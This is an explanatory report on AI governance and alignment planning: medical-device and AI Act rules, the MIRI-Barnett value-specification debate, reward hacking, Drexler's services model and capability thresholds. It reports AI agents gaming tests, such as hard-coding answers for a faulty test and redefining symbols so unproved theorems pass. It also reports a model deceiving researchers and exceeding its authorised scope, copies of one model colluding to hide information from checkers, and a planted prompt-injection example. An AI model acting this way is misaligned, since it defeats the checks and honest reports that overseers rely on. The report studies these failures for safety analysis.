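Medical-device law relies on intended use more openly than the AI Act does, and it already had a rule for general-purpose software. Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, software counts as a device if its maker specifically intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, but general-purpose software does not, even when a hospital uses it. That made sense for spreadsheets, but a language model that discusses a patient's symptoms can do part of a doctor's work without anyone having declared a medical use.

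The rule still works for a company that builds a model into a product for reading X-rays. The company declares the use, tests the product on X-rays from suitable patients and is responsible for the results, whether it started with a narrow network or a general one. Regulators have mostly adjusted the procedure. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve planned software updates in advance, as long as the device keeps its intended use. In the EU, the 2026 amendment lets inspection bodies apply once for authorisation under both the medical and the AI rules.

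The amendment also makes the maker's declaration more important. AI in a regulated product now counts as a safety component only if the maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features that serve only convenience or performance do not count. This spares makers unnecessary inspections, but it gives them a reason to describe a feature as a convenience.

### The case for regulating uses

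Much of the harm these tools were meant to prevent happens in a particular use. A model that could write a rejection letter hurts no applicant until an employer relies on it. Once somebody builds a general model into a hiring, credit or medical product, the tools have the inputs they were missing: a decision, a population and often an outcome. Agarwal and colleagues could measure a gap in refusals only because they had their language models act as underwriters. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) did the same for models that grade call-centre workers. It measured how often the verdict flipped and how much the score changed when the researchers altered a detail such as the worker's identity.

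A duty that attaches to the decision is even more durable. Regulation B, an American rule on lending, requires a lender to give specific, principal reasons when it refuses credit. The lender must give them whether a clerk, a scoring formula or a language model drafted them, although Agarwal and colleagues note that regulators have yet to work out how the rule applies to reasons a model wrote.

| Tool | Applied to a finished product with one use | Applied to a general model or chatbot |
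|---|---|---|
| AI Act's sorting by intended purpose | Held in design, but the high-risk duties start only in December 2027 | Broke; lawmakers patched it with a separate chapter and draft guidelines |
| Group fairness measures | Held | Broke; tests in specific contexts replace them in part |
| Model cards | Held | Patched; more disclosure, but results are hard to compare |
| Medical-device rules | Held | Do not apply unless the maker declares a medical use |

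The defence is weakest when people use a model directly rather than through a company's product. The recruiter with 200 applications has bought no hiring product, and people who want to do harm don't declare it. The 2026 amendment deals with one such case by banning AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers systems that their makers intend for this purpose, and also any system that produces such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if its maker has not added reasonable safeguards. The maker of a general image generator can therefore break the law without declaring a forbidden use. The ban began to apply in December 2026, a year before the first of the high-risk duties.

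## Checking alignment plans that expected human values to be hard to convey

The maker of a hiring program can state its purpose in one sentence because people fill in what the sentence leaves out. In the 2000s and 2010s, alignment researchers worried about a much more capable machine that would act on such a sentence with nobody filling the gaps. Value specification, which Taylor and colleagues included among their research areas in 2016, is the task of filling those gaps in advance. Language models can discuss right and wrong in ordinary English, so they seem to help with this task more than with any other part of the older plans. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much the models help.

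### An incomplete wish

In mathematical terms, the rational agent of the older safety research picks the action *a* with the highest expected score:

*a*\* = argmaxₐ E[*U*(outcome) | *a*].

*U* is the function the designers wrote down. The formula doesn't include *V*, people's own ranking of outcomes. If *U* leaves out something that matters in *V*, the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in *U*.

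Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated how hard human values are to convey in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the story, a man in a wheelchair sits outside a burning building while his mother is trapped inside. He owns an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. It doesn't accept English, so he selects his mother's body from a photograph and asks for outcomes that put it as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.

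The same wish becomes more dangerous as the machine gets better at finding plans. Suppose a weak machine can find only two plans: she waits at a window 5 metres from the centre, or she walks down the stairs to a spot 20 metres away. It chooses the stairs, and the wish looks safe. A stronger machine also finds that a gas main explosion would throw her 60 metres, and chooses that.

Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In his example, a man wants his mother alive, but also healthy and not traumatised. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky wrote that the list of such judgments is finite but not short, and that adding one exception at a time will not complete it.

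*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the same gap in a system that isn't superintelligent. If designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. They can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they can't add one for everything else the robot could damage. They want the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but in 2016 they had no way to put that phrase into a reward function.

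### Machine ethics, one domain at a time

Philosophers who worked on machine ethics started instead with machines that handled a few moral rules. James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine in 2006. An ethical-impact agent has moral consequences, as almost any tool can. An implicit ethical agent is built to behave well, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount without representing honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and works out what to do from them. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgments, and has the consciousness, intentionality and free will that we normally attribute to adults.

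MedEthEx, a program from the same period, was an example of an explicit agent. It advised health workers on one kind of decision, whether to try again to persuade a patient who had refused treatment. It weighed a few duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and preventing harm.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen used two scales in their 2009 book on moral machines, one for a machine's autonomy and one for its sensitivity to moral considerations. At the low end, designers make all the moral choices in advance. Further up, the machine can assess some moral considerations itself. Full moral agency lies at the high end of both scales.

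Neither scheme requires a machine to pass through every stage. In the practical work that went with them, though, researchers would first get the rules right in one domain, such as medical consent, then widen the range, and reach broad moral judgment last.

In 2023, GPT-4 could discuss a patient's refusal, a broken promise or a disputed inheritance, even though nobody had encoded the duties involved. It fits poorly into Moor's scheme because nobody can list the principles it applies, which was possible for MedEthEx, and its answers don't show whether it has the consciousness of a full ethical agent. Wallach and Allen's scales work better because they measure sensitivity and autonomy separately, so an early chatbot scores fairly high on sensitivity and low on autonomy.

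Building narrow systems first made them easier to check. The makers of MedEthEx could read its rules and check them against most of the cases it would handle before anyone extended it to a new domain. Developers lose this advantage when a model answers moral questions of every kind from the start, because they have no small domain to check first.

### Barnett's argument

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should change some minds at MIRI. He named Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Other people had already accused them of expecting AI to misunderstand human values, and Barnett put a disclaimer at the top of his essay to say that he was not making that accusation. His argument was narrower:

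1. An instruction can go wrong in two ways. It may fail to capture what the person wants, or whoever receives it may not want to carry it out.
2. MIRI's researchers presented both problems as hard for AI. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron, and called it fairly realistic. He had also written that it would be no easy task to extract preferences safely from a model of a person.
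3. To solve the first problem, people need a function they can consult openly, which rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. A machine that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, because it might lie or stay silent.
4. GPT-4 comes close to providing one. It gives reasonable answers to moral questions, usually does what a user meant and not just what the user literally said, and does so in text that anyone can read.
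5. Developers could soon ask a successor whether an outcome is good or bad and use its answers as the value function.
6. The first problem has therefore turned out easier than MIRI suggested, and its researchers should consider alignment as a whole somewhat easier than they did before.

The fifth step resembles Eric Drexler's earlier proposal, from 2019, that machines learn to predict what people would approve of. Barnett did not claim that the second problem was solved. He thought a complete solution would require at least a much better understanding of what happens inside neural networks.

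He also guessed that MIRI had found the first problem so daunting because it expected machines to understand natural language only just before AGI, which would leave no time to use that understanding for alignment. Bostrom had described much the same expectation in 2014, when he reported the view that adult-level language was AI-complete.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished between what an AI can predict and what it prefers. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what a victim wants without wanting the victim to have it. He argued that better predictions of human judgment help with alignment about as much as smoother ball bearings help with a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but fails for other reasons.

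Yudkowsky holds that the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much developers have to get into an AI's preferences. In May 2024, he repeated this in a note he added to the story of the fire. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI, and wrote that the story is about what a superintelligence would need to value, not what it would be unable to understand.

Soares disagreed about which part of specification is hard. He thought it was naming a goal that stays good when an extremely powerful machine pursues it as far as it can, rather than working out, for example, that somebody should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He didn't think ordinary people could name such a goal directly, so a model that answers moral questions as well as they do couldn't either. He put choosing the right goal at less than a fifth of the alignment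 problem, and thought most of the rest was getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. He also quoted a warning from the abstract of his earlier paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

Bensinger asked what a model's opinion adds, since an AI could already ask a person. He also explained why a machine that predicts well won't necessarily have good values. Training can correct a machine's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to mistakes in chemistry, but a machine can be just as good at chemistry without caring about human welfare.

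Other participants answered both points. They said a language model could check every step of another system's work, unlike a person on the telephone, who is slow and doesn't know the details. They added that developers decide what training penalises, so they can penalise bad conduct as well as false beliefs. Bensinger replied that this wouldn't distinguish a machine that shares its trainers' goals from one that has learned to please them in order to reach some unrelated goal, because both would behave well in training.

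### What would settle it?

Part of the dispute comes from two different uses of the phrase "human values". Barnett uses it to mean roughly what people say when asked what is good or what they would do, which GPT-4 can supply. Yudkowsky often used it to mean what people would want after they had learned far more and thought for far longer. Surveys of present opinion don't contain that answer, and GPT-4 could not work it out.

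Barnett fairly replied that Yudkowsky himself had advised developers to begin with a machine that carries out limited tasks, such as curing a disease without killing the patients, and had thought that specifying even that much would be very difficult. Ordinary judgment may be enough for a limited task.

| Person | Concedes | Still maintains |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | MIRI didn't expect AI to misunderstand values; making an AI care about them is unsolved | Stating values proved easier than MIRI had suggested |
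| Yudkowsky | He did not expect GPT-4, so his older explanations lack caveats that readers now need | Predicting human judgment was always the easier side of the problem |
| Soares | Describing a goal indirectly, as whatever people would want on reflection, may well work | Good answers to moral questions don't identify a goal that is safe to pursue without limit |
| Bensinger | He and Yudkowsky didn't foresee such good language ability so early, and changed some of their models of AI | Language ability opens some research directions but leaves the main problem standing |

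Bensinger's concession about the order of events is the clearest sign that MIRI expected some developments in the wrong order. Whether this mistake damaged the plan depends on how much of the plan needed someone to write values down. Barnett thought a large part of it did, while the MIRI researchers said a small part did.

Barnett offered to bet that models would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. The bet can't settle the disagreement, because the MIRI researchers expected the same result. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligence should do, to see whether it would produce the indirect approach on its own. He considered this only loosely connected to the ability that mattered.

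A more direct test would check whether a model's judgment stays reliable when a machine searches for the plans it scores highest. Suppose a judge model approves one disastrous plan in 10,000 and gives that plan the highest possible score. A person who asks it about ten plans has a 0.1% chance of seeing such a mistake. A machine that searches 100,000 plans for the best score has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one, and it can't use the score to tell that a good plan is better. The judge could meet Barnett's standard of being as reliable as a careful person and still be useless for Soares's purpose.

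Researchers could train stronger and stronger systems to satisfy a fixed judge, and have people closely examine the plans it rates highest. If people kept agreeing with the judge, Barnett's value function would have worked as he hoped. If they disagreed more as the search got stronger, human values would still be hard to specify, even with language models. Neither result would show whether a system cares about the goal. To learn that, researchers would also need to know how it behaves when it has good reason to believe that nobody will check.

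### Plain instructions, broken in 2026

By 2026 developers could give agents a rule in ordinary language and see whether they obeyed it. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex work with less human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) says that in OpenAI's own tests the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

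*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. One measured whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other whether it reported what it had done. OpenAI had expected a more capable model, so it is unlikely that Astra was just worse at reading instructions, though these short news accounts don't rule that out. They also show that OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release.

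Groups of agents have broken rules too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were supposed to prove mathematical theorems. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproved statement trivially true without changing its text. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the platform saved it in a shared library where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

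In an incident at OpenAI, agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have encouraged bad behaviour that had already begun.

### Reward hacking then and now

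In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means scoring well on a formal measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Their example was an office-cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If its reward depends on cleaning up messes, it can make more of them. If designers notice that a good cleaner uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

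In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 language-model agents. Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code, one of which was wrong, as if a test for an adding program expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test, so an agent could pass it only by writing in a special case, which its instructions forbade. The instructions told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not complete the task as specified.

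Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its behaviour depended heavily on what it saw before submitting its code. The rates below come from several of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, after reading that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
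| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The cleaning robot cheats because its reward is its only information about what its designers want. Vaid's agents also had a description in plain English, and the low rate of cheating among agents working alone shows that the model could apply it. So a missing description of what people wanted can't explain most of the cheating. The experiments support the claim by Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger that knowing what people want would not be enough.

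They give less support to the idea that the agents had a fixed goal of their own. Nobody changed the model's weights during the experiments. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the tendency came mostly from the conversation.

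Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, and that a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying by another model, GPT-4.1, fell from 86% to 44%, so some agents may also have taken the test as a better guide than the rule to what the user wanted. If so, the failure is still partly one of specification, because the agents received two conflicting signals and followed the wrong one.

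The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. So language-model agents don't have to behave this way, and the difference may come partly from how developers train them. Ranking companies by this result would be rash, since Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

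Several defences from 2016 apply to the new agents with little change. Amodei and colleagues proposed trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in place to detect whether a system exploits them. Vaid's faulty tests work in much the same way. Amodei and colleagues also proposed combining several measures of success, because cheating on all of them would be harder, and Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has also passed hidden tests. The 2016 paper also called for an active checker to look for false successes. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves. The 2016 proposals concerned a single agent and its reward, and did not address agents that learn from each other's rejected work.

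The concept of reward hacking still applies even though narrow and general systems didn't arrive in the order these plans expected, because its definition only requires a gap between what people measure and what they want. That gap can exist whether the system is narrow or general, and whether or not it understands language.

### Vases and other side effects

The work on side effects carried over less well. Amodei and colleagues considered giving an agent a general penalty for changing its surroundings, so that designers would not have to list every vase. In the simplest version, the agent receives

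*R* − λ · *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀),

where *R* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the present state of the room, *s*ₜ, is from its starting state, *s*₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They pointed out that such an agent would also try to stop other people from changing anything. It could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room. A spinning fan might count as constant or as changing all the time.

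"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discussed penalizing an agent for changing its environment, and suggested starting with toy worlds in which a simulated agent has to move a block past randomly placed vases without being told to avoid them. The penalty was meant to stand in for the common sense that such agents lacked. A language model can predict without a formula that people will mind a broken vase, because it has read a great deal about people who were upset over broken things. The penalty also depends on measuring how far the environment has moved from its original state, which is much harder to define for an agent that works with files, messages and accounts. Deleting one file may make no difference or may ruin a company. For both reasons, developers of language-model agents probably have less use for a general penalty than its inventors hoped.

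These agents still have the problem the penalty was supposed to solve. In tests, for example, GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its authorised tasks. Another suggestion from 2016 is easier to apply to such agents. Amodei and colleagues thought a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. A company can follow the same advice by not giving a coding agent passwords it doesn't need for its task.

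## Checking the plan to build many specialised services instead of one general agent

A coding agent without passwords can do less damage, whatever goal it pursues. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, bases a plan for advanced AI on limits of this kind. Eric Drexler called the plan Comprehensive AI Services and argued that general intelligence doesn't have to sit in one machine. Developers can build a growing pool of services that each do some task, and the pool becomes general once it covers nearly everything people want done. One of the services is building new services, so people can extend the pool to new tasks.

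### One request, several services

Suppose a city engineer in Lisbon wants two pages, in Portuguese, on what Japanese researchers have learned about flood barriers.

1. A request service asks how technical the summary should be, and sets a time limit and a budget.
2. A translation service turns the question into Japanese.
3. A search service finds twelve papers.
4. The translation service turns the papers into Portuguese.
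5. A drafting service writes the summary from those twelve papers.
6. A checking service compares each statement in the draft with the papers.

If some of the papers contain scanned tables that no existing service can read, a development service trains a table reader, tests it on tables with known contents and adds it to the pool of services.

No component needs a goal beyond completing its own step. A translation service takes in text, outputs a translation and keeps nothing afterwards. Translation was one of Drexler's favourite examples because a translator gets better by knowing more about history, chemistry and human motives, so a system could know a great deal about the world and still only translate.

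### Description and advice

Drexler presented the model both as a description of where AI was going and as advice. Companies already sold services such as translation and image recognition, and they were automating parts of their own research. He expected them to continue until services covered everything, and he thought that broad, superintelligent services would, or easily could, come before superintelligent agents. He advised developers to keep to this pattern because it offered the same abilities with less danger. He thought it fortunate that the advice followed the existing trend, since people more readily adopt safety measures that don't slow them down.

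Drexler pointed out that his model doesn't depend on the order in which machines learn particular research tasks, but it does assume that services come before general agents. He also expected, less openly, that different services would come from different systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) doubted that training one system on everything in the world with a single objective was even a coherent idea. He asked what reward would turn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots into one task. A partial answer came the following February with GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next word. That objective covers chemistry and Greek, because people write about both, but it doesn't cover controlling a robot.

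Part of Drexler's description is almost impossible to refute because any AI that people find useful fits his model. He wrote that "comprehensive" in the model meant the same as "general" in AGI, and that useful general agents also counted as services. It is easier to test his claims that separate systems would do separate tasks and that nobody would have a strong practical reason to build a general agent.

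### Why services looked safer

A machine with an open-ended goal has reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A translation system that developers score on quality and cost does better by finishing quickly and using less computing power. Drexler therefore expected bounded tasks to remove much of the motive for seizing power, however intelligent the system was.

Drexler also expected that developers could test each component alone, ask several systems for competing proposals and use others to look for faults. Other writers had argued that superintelligent agents would share so much knowledge and reasoning that several of them would behave as one, which would make such checks worthless. Drexler thought diverse, task-focused systems would avoid this problem.

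In Drexler's model, rapid improvement comes from development services building better components, rather than from an agent rewriting itself, as is usually imagined. The finished components don't change while people use them, so testers can examine the same version that customers will get. Drexler also hoped that powerful security services would already exist by the time somebody built a dangerous agent.

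He did not claim that services were safe. They could help criminals, produce addictive products or make it easier to build dangerous agents, and a group of interacting services might start to behave like an agent even though nobody had designed it to. He saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought people would probably build general agents unless somebody prevented it.

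### The 2023 review

In July 2023 Drexler reviewed much of the report and added comments. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems, but that one general technology had come to provide translation, conversation, medical answers and computer code.

One of Drexler's main arguments in 2019 was that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because developers would have to pack every function into one system. Language models gave developers a way to do that. Drexler conceded that this weakened his argument considerably, though not decisively. He also conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them.

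He still thought the overall model fitted well. Companies adapt general models to particular tasks with extra training and prompts, so generality makes specialisation easier. Language models could also predict what people would object to, as he had hoped in 2019. He was less comfortable with their ability to play almost any character, since a model that can imitate people can also imitate a dangerous agent.

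Matthew Barnett had criticised Drexler's report a month earlier in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. He used invented figures to explain why separate systems had lost out to general ones. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate one task from scratch, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating one task costs the same either way, but automating ten costs $10 trillion from scratch and $1.009 trillion with the general model.

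Barnett still expected some specialisation, because small models are cheaper to run. But he pointed out that most important systems would be built on a few base models, so a flaw in one could spread through the whole economy. He thought that having only a few developers to control might roughly offset this risk.

The review is more convincing about services than about the systems that provide them. Drexler often checked broad claims that were obviously true, such as that AI provides services. Barnett's objection was about what was inside the services, and he and Drexler largely agreed on that.

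### Teams and single agents in 2026

By January 2026 Drexler had restated the model in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 articles and which he wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude. He described intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", and wrote that systems with many components had become dominant. He thought people could get trustworthy results from the way they arrange the components, even if they don't trust each one individually. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credited him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a collection of interacting services.

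Companies do build products this way. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave the example of a financial report in *Distributional AGI Safety*. One agent plans the work and assigns tasks, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first then combines the results. They argued that AGI itself might first appear as such a "patchwork" of agents, none of which would be general enough alone.

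A simple model from Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, shows when a team of specialists is worth having. Each worker has a coding skill *a* and a writing skill *b*, and a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills,

*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*),

which punishes a weakness in either. A coder with skills (9, 1) scores 1.8, and so does a writer with (1, 9). Together they average (5, 5) and score 5. Two copies of the coder still average (9, 1) and still score 1.8. A general model with skills (6, 6) would score 6 alone and beat the mixed team. Copies of one model can share out the work and finish sooner, but they don't fill each other's gaps.

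Dividing work among agents can also make them perform worse. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because agents lost context when they handed work over. In another 2025 study, adding agents cut performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Newer models may do better, but OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems also struggled to get them to divide the work. In training, the agents tended to drift into working independently.

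A company therefore has a practical reason to give a long job to one general agent that keeps the whole context, and by late 2026 such agents often finished a day's software work. This counts against Drexler's claim that general agents offered "no compelling value". A day of programming with a deadline and a budget is still a bounded task, as Drexler could reply, but the customer receives a finished program without the separate steps that made a chain of services easy to inspect.

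Other critics doubt that dividing the work solves the hardest part of the problem. If the Lisbon engineer had asked for a completely new kind of flood barrier, the service that invented it would need most of the intelligence in the system, so people would still have to decide whether to trust a very capable machine. Drexler's answer is to have competing systems propose designs and other systems criticise them, which works only if the reviewing systems can understand the designs.

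The later version of the plan is also harder to test. In his sympathetic guide *How and why to read Drexler on AI* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt explained that Drexler's recent writing is meant to show readers what people could build, and is not quite a prediction or a prescription. Some commenters on the guide found the restatement too vague to assess, and one complained that Drexler had ignored important questions since the original report.

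### Specialised systems and restricted roles

Drexler's plan can still work with general models only if its safety benefits don't depend on what each component can do. A specialised system lacks abilities outside its task because its developers either never trained them or removed them. A restricted role limits what a system may see, do and remember, whatever its abilities. In a 2023 essay on what he called open agencies, Drexler wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large general models could fill every role.

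A specialised translator and a general model doing the same job can behave differently when something goes wrong. Suppose one of the twelve Japanese papers contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to recommend a certain manufacturer. A program trained only to translate would put that sentence into Portuguese like any other, but a general model might follow it. If the specialised translator obtained a bank password, it could do nothing with it, while a general model might be able to use it.

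Restricted roles are enough for bounded tasks if software enforces the limits. A translation service that isn't connected to an email account can't send an email. An instruction alone is a weaker limit because the model may not follow it. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, went beyond its authorised tasks in OpenAI's tests.

Roles can also limit what a model carries from one task to the next. In Vaid's programming tests, the tendency to keep cheating came mostly from the conversation, so starting a fresh copy for each task removed most of that tendency without using a specialised model.

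Separate checks catch fewer errors when copies of one model fill every role. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a serious error and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of all drafts go out with an undetected error. A copy of the drafter may have the same blind spots and miss, say, 60% of the errors, which raises the figure to 6%. A second independent checker would cut the 1% to 0.1%, while another copy might hardly change the 6%. The checker has to make different mistakes from the drafter, but it doesn't have to be specialised. A general model from another developer could help if its training was different enough.

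Deliberate deception raises a similar problem. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, because copies are less likely to work against each other. But *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), in which Drexler reprints part of the 2019 report, lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. Both points can be true, since whatever helps copies cooperate on a report could also help them hide something in it. Developers can restrict which copies communicate and wipe their memories between tasks, but assigning one copy to audit another doesn't make the underlying models different.

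Testing each component separately is also less informative than Drexler hoped. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that better coordination alone can raise a group's ability. Tests of the individual agents would miss this improvement because the agents themselves have not changed.

| Expected benefit | What it requires | If copies of one general model fill every role |
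|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks | Restricted roles that software enforces | Kept |
| Steps that people can inspect | Restricted roles and readable messages | Kept, unless the copies hide information in the messages |
| Separate checks | Systems that make different mistakes | Weakened |
| No ability to misuse other skills | Specialised components | Lost |
| Improvement without a self-modifying agent | Development kept apart from use | Kept |
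| Security services ready before dangerous agents | The expected order, with enough time between | Doubtful |

Specialised components are therefore worth the extra resources mainly where the protection comes from a component lacking a skill. A search service that never learned to write attack software can't write it, whatever users ask. Some people have proposed laws that would allow only narrow systems, but most of the benefits in the table don't require such laws.

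The last row depends on timing. Chatbots offered a broad range of services from 2022, years before agents could often do a day's work alone, so Drexler's order held in one respect. But he was counting on services strong enough to contain a dangerous agent, and the same general models now power both the services and the agents. Defenders may get a better model at the same time as the people who build such an agent, but they can't count on getting it first.

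## Checking today's capability thresholds

Drexler hoped that security services would exist before dangerous agents did, but nothing in his plan guaranteed it. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to enforce a similar sequence themselves. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and promises that if a model has it, then certain safeguards will be in place. This promise is called an if-then commitment, and the named level of ability is a capability threshold. The company publishes its thresholds and safeguards in a policy called a frontier safety framework.

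These promises contain no dates, so they don't become wrong just because AI advances faster than their authors expected. They can still depend on an order of events. A threshold plan can assume that:

- tests detect an ability before it can do harm;
- safeguards are ready before a model reaches the threshold;
- lower levels come before higher ones, and the expected kinds of risk before others;
- governments act before models reach the highest levels.

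### One threshold, from test to safeguard

A model reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold in 2026, and the company described most of the steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

1. OpenAI had defined the threshold in advance. A model is at the "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a general goal.
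2. In early August OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, and found large gains in programming and cybersecurity.
3. On the evening of 6 August it considered these results together with expert assessments, and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level.
4. That conclusion triggered safeguards. OpenAI isolated the testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and monitored its written reasoning whenever it worked as an agent. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.
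5. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

OpenAI acted in the third step without proof that Astra had the ability. Waiting for proof may leave a model dangerous for weeks while the testers argue, but a company that acts whenever it can't rule out the danger will sometimes add safeguards that a model didn't need.

### The companies' frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

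| Developer | Risk areas | Levels | What a level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | One | Filters that block dangerous requests, access controls and security, at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 |
| | New chemical and biological weapons | One | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | One | A published account of the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk |
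| | Automated research, for now only in AI | One | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development, alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds | Alert: a response plan. Critical level: stronger security and a reasoned safety case before release |

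Anthropic's threshold for misalignment depends partly on how people use a model. A model meets the threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross the threshold without training a new model. The other thresholds mostly concern what a model can do.

OpenAI chose which areas to track by five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring risks to be measurable makes thresholds usable, but it excludes dangers that nobody knows how to test for. The Decoder reported that OpenAI put several of these in a separate group for research, including models that copy themselves, deliberately do badly on tests, or bypass safety mechanisms.

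Governments have begun to require such documents. Anthropic (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act in its announcement of the policy's third version. These rules require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but leave much of the choice of thresholds to them. Anthropic explains in a separate compliance framework how it meets its legal duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what it has told regulators.

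### Do tests come before harm?

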